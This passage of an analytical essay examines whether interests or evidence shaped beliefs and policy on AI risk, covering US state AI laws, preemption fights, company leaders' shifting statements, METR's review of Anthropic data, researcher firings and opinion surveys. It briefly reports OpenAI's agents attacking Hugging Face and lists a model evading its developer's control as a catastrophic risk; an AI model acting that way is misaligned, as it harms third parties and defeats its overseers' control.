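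Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency and found that the evidence for several catastrophic risks had grown. That September he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 before signing it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
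|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Take reasonable care against catastrophe; be able to shut the model down; hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | In the bill that legislators passed, but not in the final law |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
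| Result | Veto, September 2024 | Law, September 2025 | Law, December 2025 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It lists causes including help with making weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Legislators thus kept the theory of risk behind SB 1047 but removed the duties that developers most disliked.

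The British Parliament did something similar in 1825, when it relaxed quarantine while still officially believing in contagion. In both cases, the people who would have borne the cost seem to have had more influence on the policy than on the accepted theory. There are other explanations for California's change of course. Some of SB 1047's opponents were scholars with no commercial interest in the outcome, and a cautious legislator might want to collect information for a few years before deciding what to forbid.

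Leading the Future did not prevent either law. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after the network started, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after the network announced its campaign against Bores. The network may have helped soften the RAISE Act, but the companies were also lobbying Hochul directly.

### The fight over preemption

A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban in July. Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn, but dropped the idea. Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws could not by itself cancel any of them. Leading the Future was still asking for a national rulebook in November 2026.

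Almost every senator voted against the moratorium, but they did not all share the same theory of AI risk. Some wanted to protect state laws on children's safety, some wanted to protect musicians whose voices AI can imitate, and others thought the federal government should not stop states from regulating AI. Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium and later proposed her own national framework. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI might support preemption if the federal rules were strict, because one law would cover every developer. OpenAI says that only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic also supports the laws in California and New York. Even if both companies wanted a national law, they might disagree about what it should require.

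In his order, Trump used the falling-behind theory, arguing that AI companies must be free of cumbersome rules if America is to win the race. His main example of a bad state law was Colorado's ban on discrimination by AI systems in important decisions. He was therefore using the theory mainly against a law based on present harms, though California and New York also had reason to worry about the order.

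Leading the Future could not have been the source of the administration's view, because it was formed after the House voted for its moratorium in May 2025 and the White House published its AI plan in July. Fortune reported that the network adopted Sacks's position. Its donors may still have influenced the administration earlier and by other means. Andreessen and Horowitz had supported Trump in 2024, and technology companies wrote seven-figure cheques for his inauguration, as Tech Oversight points out.

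The Biden administration also acted on the falling-behind theory, at the industry's expense. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and American chipmakers lost a large market. In December 2025 Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were more powerful than those previously allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The government applies the theory strictly to state laws that companies dislike but loosely to exports they profit from, as we would expect if the industry's interests shaped its policy. But Sacks and others argued that selling China chips would keep it dependent on American technology, so the theory can also be used to defend the exports.

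Another decision is hard to explain by industry interests. In June 2026 the administration banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful model, and the company had to restrict access for everyone. This hurt an American AI company, although Anthropic was also funding the campaign against the industry's preferred law.

### From safety to security

Governments changed their vocabulary on AI faster than they changed their laws. In November 2023, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard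 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center's new duties included comparing American systems with those of adversaries and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies.

US policy on AI seems to have shifted without much change in what experts believed. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office, though no new finding had shown that AI was safer. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier, so the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that same day cannot explain the decision. That model was close to the best American ones, which was real evidence that the race was close. Its release may have made the new policy easier to defend and encouraged other governments to follow.

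Party politics explains the American Safety Institute's new name better than company lobbying does. Republicans associated the word "safety" with Biden and with attempts to control what people could say online. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, had asked Congress to make the institute permanent. They had little reason to want it weakened, since its tests were voluntary and helped to reassure customers.

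The new names also hide how much of the old work survived. Britain's institute runs the alignment research programme described earlier, and the White House plan of July 2025 called for more research on how to understand and control AI systems. Officials could keep working on loss of control if they called it security. They could not relabel work on bias in the same way, so the change of language hurt the present-harms theory most.

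### Britain and the European Union

British law limits what parties and outside campaigners may spend before a general election, so no company could pay for an equivalent of the American super PACs. The government still shifted from talking about AI safety to talking about AI security within weeks of Trump's return. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in 2024, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Ministers reportedly delayed the bill partly to stay aligned with the United States. This change evidently did not require election spending. Private lobbying may have contributed, as may a wish to attract investment from AI companies, which Britain needs more than the United States does.

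The European Commission's 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act mostly concerned present harms, with strict rules for AI in hiring, policing and other sensitive decisions. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, legislators added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in late 2023, when France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, but the final law of 2024 kept them. Developers of the most advanced models can sign a code of practice, published in 2025, that commits them to assessing the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

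The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed postponing the strict rules on hiring, policing and similar uses, which had been due in 2026. Those rules would burden thousands of European businesses, while the duties for the most advanced models fall on a few companies, most of them American. This is what we would expect if commercial interests decided which rules to delay. The Commission said instead that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and it did not argue that discrimination by AI had become less harmful.

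## What companies and researchers said as their interests changed

Historians can date Charles Maclean's writings, so they know he had denied contagion for about twenty years before the Levant Company backed him. We can date speeches, essays and testimony about AI in the same way, and compare what people said before and after they founded a company, left a job or overtook their rivals. We also have to ask whether the evidence changed over the same period.

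### Warnings before there was anything to sell

Mathematicians described how people could lose control of machines long before there was an AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, published a version of the argument in *Science* that is close to today's. He wrote that people who give a goal to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure it is the goal they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good added the idea of self-improvement. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

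One of Wiener's first critics was Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program had learned to play draughts. He published a refutation in *Science* the same year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only works out the consequences of what people put into it. This view suited IBM, which sold computers to nervous customers, but Samuel knew his program well and may simply have believed what he wrote.

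No company in 1960 could have made money by warning about superintelligent machines. Profit may still help explain why the loss-of-control theory spread after 2015, when people who believed it began running companies.

Some of these people believed AI was dangerous before they co-founded their companies. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But by May he was proposing an AI laboratory to Elon Musk, and in December he co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei's case is clearer. He recalls in his November 2026 essay that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

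### Too alarming or too reassuring

Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or to obtain rules that rivals will struggle to meet. (Getting regulation to serve an industry or company instead of the public is called regulatory capture.) Others accuse them of playing the danger down to avoid regulation.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The announcement drew a great deal of publicity. OpenAI had no product to sell, but it set up a for-profit arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. In November, OpenAI released the full model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, accuses Anthropic of using warnings about AI risk as marketing, writing that the company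 already has a marketing department called "existential risk".

The regulatory capture argument rests on fixed costs. If a law requires an audit that costs $5 million, a company with $5 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $50 million pays 10 per cent. Large companies may therefore welcome a rule they would not choose if they had no competitors.

The opposite accusation recalls the tobacco and asbestos companies, and it fits the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047.

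Critics have objected to both Amodei's alarm and his optimism. Trent finds the alarm self-serving, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that things can turn out well. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, was puzzled that some people still took the whole industry's disturbing warnings for "galaxy brained marketing". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so a critic could call his puzzlement marketing too. These accusations are testable only if critics say in advance what a self-interested company would not do.

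| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings cluster around product launches and fundraising; the company's public claims go beyond its own data | Warnings that lose the company customers; internal data that show faster progress than the company admits |
| Regulatory capture | Support for rules whose costs fall on smaller or weaker rivals | Support for exempting those rivals |
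| Playing danger down | Milder statements when binding rules come closer | Requests for binding rules that would restrict the company itself |

A company could also warn about AI in general while presenting its own models as the safe ones. A critic can test that accusation by comparing the company's claims about its own products with what outsiders find.

### David Sacks's charge

On 13 October 2025 Clark published a speech about his hopes and fears for AI in *Import AI 431*. He said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*) and described it as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media). The next day David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for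 a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

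The exemption is strong evidence against the charge as Sacks made it, because a company trying to crush startups with regulation would not propose exempting them. The exemption is less complete than Amodei's statement suggests, since smaller developers must still report serious incidents if they train models above a certain size, though few startups can afford to train a model that large. But the exemption is not evidence about Anthropic's intentions toward large rivals such as Meta and xAI. Sacks could have made a narrower charge, like Karpf's, that Anthropic wanted to impose its own practices on competitors of its own size.

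Amodei's other example is more mixed. He wrote that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. But in the same statement he opposed selling advanced American chips to China, and a ban on those sales would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Sacks had interests as well, since he was a venture capitalist and venture capitalists own shares in startups. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). It is hard to see what Hoffman gained by praising OpenAI's competitor, but he is also a venture capitalist with interests in many companies.

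### Sam Altman's two hearings

Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He wanted to spare startups and open-source projects. He also said that he owned no equity in OpenAI, though he had plenty of power and status at stake. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to adopt a European system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and asked for a light federal framework.

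Altman's support for licensing in 2023 is hard to reconcile with his opposition to prior approval in 2025, because a licence is a kind of prior approval. Over those two years OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold, from roughly $29 billion to $300 billion, and its competitors caught up. A licensing system might have protected OpenAI's lead in 2023, but by 2025 it might have let a Chinese company overtake OpenAI. Altman also agreed with the chairman at both hearings. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, wanted a licensing system, and Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, did not.

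Changes in the evidence explain Altman's reversal less well. Models had become much more capable since 2023, and the experts advising California's governor concluded in June 2025 that the evidence for several catastrophic risks had grown. Someone responding only to that evidence should have become more willing to accept licences. Altman might have decided that licences would work badly or that a Chinese lead was the greater danger, so we can't conclude that he was insincere. But of the cases here, his reversal most clearly supports an explanation based on interests.

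OpenAI's commercial interests more plausibly explain the remedy Sam Altman proposed at a 2023 Senate hearing than his belief that AI is dangerous. He had been writing about the risk of extinction from AI since before OpenAI existed, and two weeks after the hearing he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing it should be a global priority. OpenAI could be more reassuring in private. In September 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents obtained by *Time*. It is consistent to think that GPT-3 is harmless and that its successors may be deadly, but OpenAI had more to gain by reassuring regulators about GPT-3 while warning the public about later models.

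### Anthropic before and after it took the lead

In July 2023 Amodei testified to the Senate in favour of regulating AI, and Anthropic later supported a weaker version of California's first safety bill than its sponsor had proposed. Amodei was much less consistent about slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" and argued that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. Quartz wrote that he had delivered the warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". By September he was insisting that companies must slow down.

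Amodei said he changed his mind because, that summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both events are evidence for the loss-of-control theory. But Anthropic's commercial position had changed in the same months. Karpf pointed out that the company was by then winning the AI race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Because the evidence and Anthropic's interests changed together, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects on Amodei's views.

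A common speed limit would suit the company in front. If a rival is three months behind and everyone agrees to work at half speed, the rival will need six months to reach the leader's present position. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and in November he acknowledged that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example works better for a leading company.

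The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all agreed on the day the essay appeared, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Companies trailing Anthropic should have refused if preserving a lead were the whole explanation. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between competitors. Agreeing committed them to very little, because none of them had to slow down until governments or rivals joined in. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access was a bigger commitment, since it did not depend on anyone else acting first. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, are effective only because the threat of government penalties backs them.

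Warnings can also cost a company sales. According to Parekh, the American government's decision to restrict Anthropic's best models in June 2026 kept them off the market for twenty days. Anthropic's warnings may or may not have influenced that decision. Amodei talked about danger more afterwards, whereas a company that used it only as advertising might have talked about it less.

### What Anthropic's own data showed

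If Anthropic's warnings were advertising, we would expect its public claims to exceed what its internal data showed. Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR examined that data and interviewed staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's own help was probably much of the reason. METR also compared Anthropic's August public risk report with a private version. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the public report understated the acceleration.

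This result goes against the advertising explanation and is closer to what we would expect if the company were playing down the danger. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before taking it over completely. Both reports were more reassuring than METR thought the evidence justified, while Amodei's September essay was alarming. Perhaps the company describes the risk differently to essay readers and to risk assessors, or perhaps Amodei noticed the change sooner than the people who wrote the reports.

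The acceleration METR found may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's staff disagreed about the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would want to keep this information from competitors whether it was worried about a dangerous race or only wanted to win.

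### Two companies, one question

Google DeepMind had a similar commercial interest in whether AI was speeding up its own development, but it gave a different answer. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes. DeepMind credited its latest model's unusually good results to more computing power and better organisation.

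Anthropic and Google DeepMind both sell advanced models. Seeming to pull further ahead of competitors would attract investors and talented staff to either company, but it would also attract regulators. These shared interests therefore cannot explain why Anthropic reported an acceleration and DeepMind did not. But the companies' interests were not identical. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, while Google was already listed and earned most of its money from advertisements.

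Then, on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind's commercial interests had hardly changed in those few weeks. He may have been looking at newer results, or using the term more loosely. AI could help researchers a great deal without speeding up overall progress if the remaining problems were getting harder.

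An outside test suggests another way to reconcile the two companies' claims. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. That technique, developed by human researchers, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the technique's gains. AI could therefore help greatly with well-specified tasks, which are what METR measured, and still be poor at running a whole research project. How much it speeds up a laboratory would then depend on how the laboratory divides its work.

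### Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, joined Google in 2013 and resigned in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, but added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and had other reasons to retire.

Hinton's resignation from Google seems to have affected how freely he spoke more than what he believed, since he had changed his mind before he left. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and his main fear was that governments would use AI to terrorise people. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS News that human-level AI might be 20 years away or less. Asked about AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable" and would say no more. By December 2024 he put the chance of human extinction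 within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, became alarmed at about the same time as Hinton, although he worked at a university and had no technology company to resign from. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Since Bengio and Hinton had different employers but saw the same new evidence, including ChatGPT, the evidence probably explains more of their change of view than Hinton's departure does.

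LeCun saw the same evidence and was not persuaded. In 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he called fears of AI taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous". Meta released open-weight models and had much to lose if legislators accepted those fears. If Meta's interests had produced his opinion, it might have softened after he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company, but he remained a sceptic. This is imperfect evidence of his independence, because his new company is betting that language models are the wrong route to advanced AI, so it also gains if people doubt them.

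### Who is free to speak

These comparisons depend on what people were willing or allowed to say in public. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed were barred from mentioning that the agreements existed. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements and said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

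Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He believed that refusing would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He had published a forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, the year before he joined the company, so he held this view before he had the equity, while he had it, and when he expected to lose it. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about AI.

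People can also lose their jobs over what they share. By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the allegedly shared material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

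ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' different account, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. The letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

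Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly if the information had been less embarrassing. Outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people outside the safety teams to judge that, and OpenAI has published neither.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about them had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. If the researchers are right, the remaining staff's silence is now weaker evidence that they are content.

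### People who leave are not a random sample

Employees who resign in protest usually give something up to speak, but they are not a representative sample of their colleagues. In a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 researchers, 100 are seriously alarmed about losing control of AI. In one year, 10 of those 100 resign and speak out, as do 3 of the other 900. Of the 13 researchers the public hears from, 10 (77 per cent) are alarmed, compared with 10 per cent of all the laboratory's researchers.

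Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. People who think building advanced AI is indefensible may never join a laboratory. Alarmed employees may stay because they hope to make the work safer, have unvested equity, or have seen what happened to colleagues who spoke out.

Former employees acquire new interests too. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic, which benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and depends on readers and donors taking them seriously. Neither man's new job can explain a belief he already held, but it may affect how much attention that belief now gets.

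An Anthropic employee who resigned and a colleague who stayed broadly agreed about the risk, although their interests differed. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he said that the people building these systems believed that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, according to Trent, and put his own estimate above 10 per cent within ten years. Coxon was giving up his career in the industry, while Hubinger still worked for a company about to sell its shares. But they had worked among the same colleagues and read the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two strangers. Finding out how common their view is would require an anonymous survey of everyone on the same teams, including those who had left.

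## Surveys and experiments on belief about AI risk

Surveys can reach most people who work on AI, including those who never resign in protest, testify to the Senate or publish an essay about slowing down. Surveys can also show whether beliefs about AI risk vary with employer or political party. Researchers usually need an experiment to find out whether an employer, a party or a message changed anyone's mind.

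### AI researchers and their employers

The newest large expert survey, the Delphi study of 272 specialists described earlier, is weak evidence about the views of people in the industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that of the 227 panellists who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only 9 at companies that build the most advanced models. For an opinion held by about half of those 9, the margin of error is roughly 33 percentage points.

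Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found a divide between people at leading AI companies and academics. Everyone interviewed at a leading AI company took seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, and said colleagues regularly discussed it with their leaders' encouragement. Academics had often given it little thought. One interviewee said that in an academic setting "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something".

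Company staff may take the idea seriously because they see the newest systems first, or because it makes their work seem important. The remark about funding suggests that employers may affect what people are willing to say more than what they think. Pew surveyed about 1,000 AI experts for a 2025 report and also found that those at universities were less confident than those at private companies that companies would develop AI responsibly. But someone can distrust AI companies without expecting people to lose control of AI.

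The largest survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. It asked about extinction in several ways, and in one version 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

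Researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. But people who fear extinction are also more likely to attend a talk about it. They may also be more likely to answer an email about it, which would skew the results of any survey that most people ignore.

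### Does knowledge of AI safety predict concern?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from a leading AI conference, and 111 (10 per cent) took part. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for five of them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

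| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
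| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were much more worried than everyone else. Their averages all match multiples of 1/7, and the industry averages match multiples of 1/14, so the table probably compares only 7 safety researchers with 14 people in industry. Even with so few safety researchers, their 1.7-point gap with academics on whether catastrophic risks are overstated is unlikely to be due to chance.

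Academics and people in industry differ by 0.3 points on that statement, which is less than the standard error of about 0.36, so Field's data give no good evidence that the two groups see catastrophic risk differently. People in industry were the least inclined to think that safety work wastes time, though this difference is also small.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty. About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If half of the 979 people who did not reply also agree, the share among everyone contacted would be about 53 per cent. Some experts combined concern with scepticism. Of those who responded, 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

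Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

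Some other differences look larger. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. That may be true, but people who already worry about losing control of AI have more reason to read about it than sceptics do. A training programme could also produce both the knowledge and the worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey, and these few people may account for part of the correlation between knowledge and worry.

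A small experiment within the survey provides a better test of whether people were sceptical only because they had not heard the arguments. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that did not mention extinction. If unfamiliarity with the arguments explained the scepticism, the warnings should have changed more minds than the article. Field found no clear difference. However, the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

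### Motivated reasoning and self-selection

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by a lower standard when it supports what we want to believe. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and the other finding that they did not. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better research, and on average both sides said they had become more convinced of their original view.

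An engineer with $2 million of shares in an AI company might likewise check every step of an argument that her work is dangerous, but read an argument that it is safe only once before accepting it. She would not be lying, and she might even be proud of her rigour.

But people also choose jobs that fit what they already believe, which is called self-selection. Suppose 1,000 people finish doctorates in AI, and 200 of them fear that humans will lose control of it. If 10 per cent of the fearful and 30 per cent of the others join AI companies, 20 of the 260 recruits (8 per cent) will be fearful, though nobody has changed their mind. Now suppose instead that fear has no effect on who joins, so 52 of the 260 recruits are fearful, but 32 of them talk themselves out of it after receiving shares. A survey of the companies would again find that 8 per cent were fearful.

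A correlation between employer and belief does not show whether self-selection or motivated reasoning produced it. Companies may also prefer to hire people who share their outlook, and new employees learn from their colleagues and see evidence that outsiders do not. Self-selection can hide motivated reasoning. People who fear AI may join Anthropic because its founders feared it too, so its staff could still be more worried than other researchers even if years of motivated reasoning had made them more optimistic.

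Surveying the same people before they choose a job and again a few years later would help to separate these causes. Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a job or fellowship with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups probably started with similar views. If their views later diverged, the job or fellowship would be a likely cause, but researchers would still have to work out whether money, colleagues or evidence had changed people's minds.

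### What the American public believes

Americans are mostly negative about AI, however pollsters ask. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) covers only polls that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. All five that qualified found more negative views than positive ones. The wording still affected the numbers. In June 2026 Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent of people chose, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The concerned now outnumber the excited by more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021.

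Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. Misuse thus seems to worry more people than loss of control, though many take both seriously.

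The falling-behind theory is the White House's favourite, but it is less popular with the public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. In an earlier Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording of the Fox News question made caution sound attractive, but the AP-NORC poll, which asked about each priority separately, also found less support for competing with China.

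### Has AI risk become partisan?

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the gap had closed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), which reports an October 2025 survey, also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to consider the public's interests.

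Democrats have since become the more worried party. The table's figures on concern come from Pew. The September figures on speed come from AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults, as reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The June figures on speed come from YouGov (2026), and the last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

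| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
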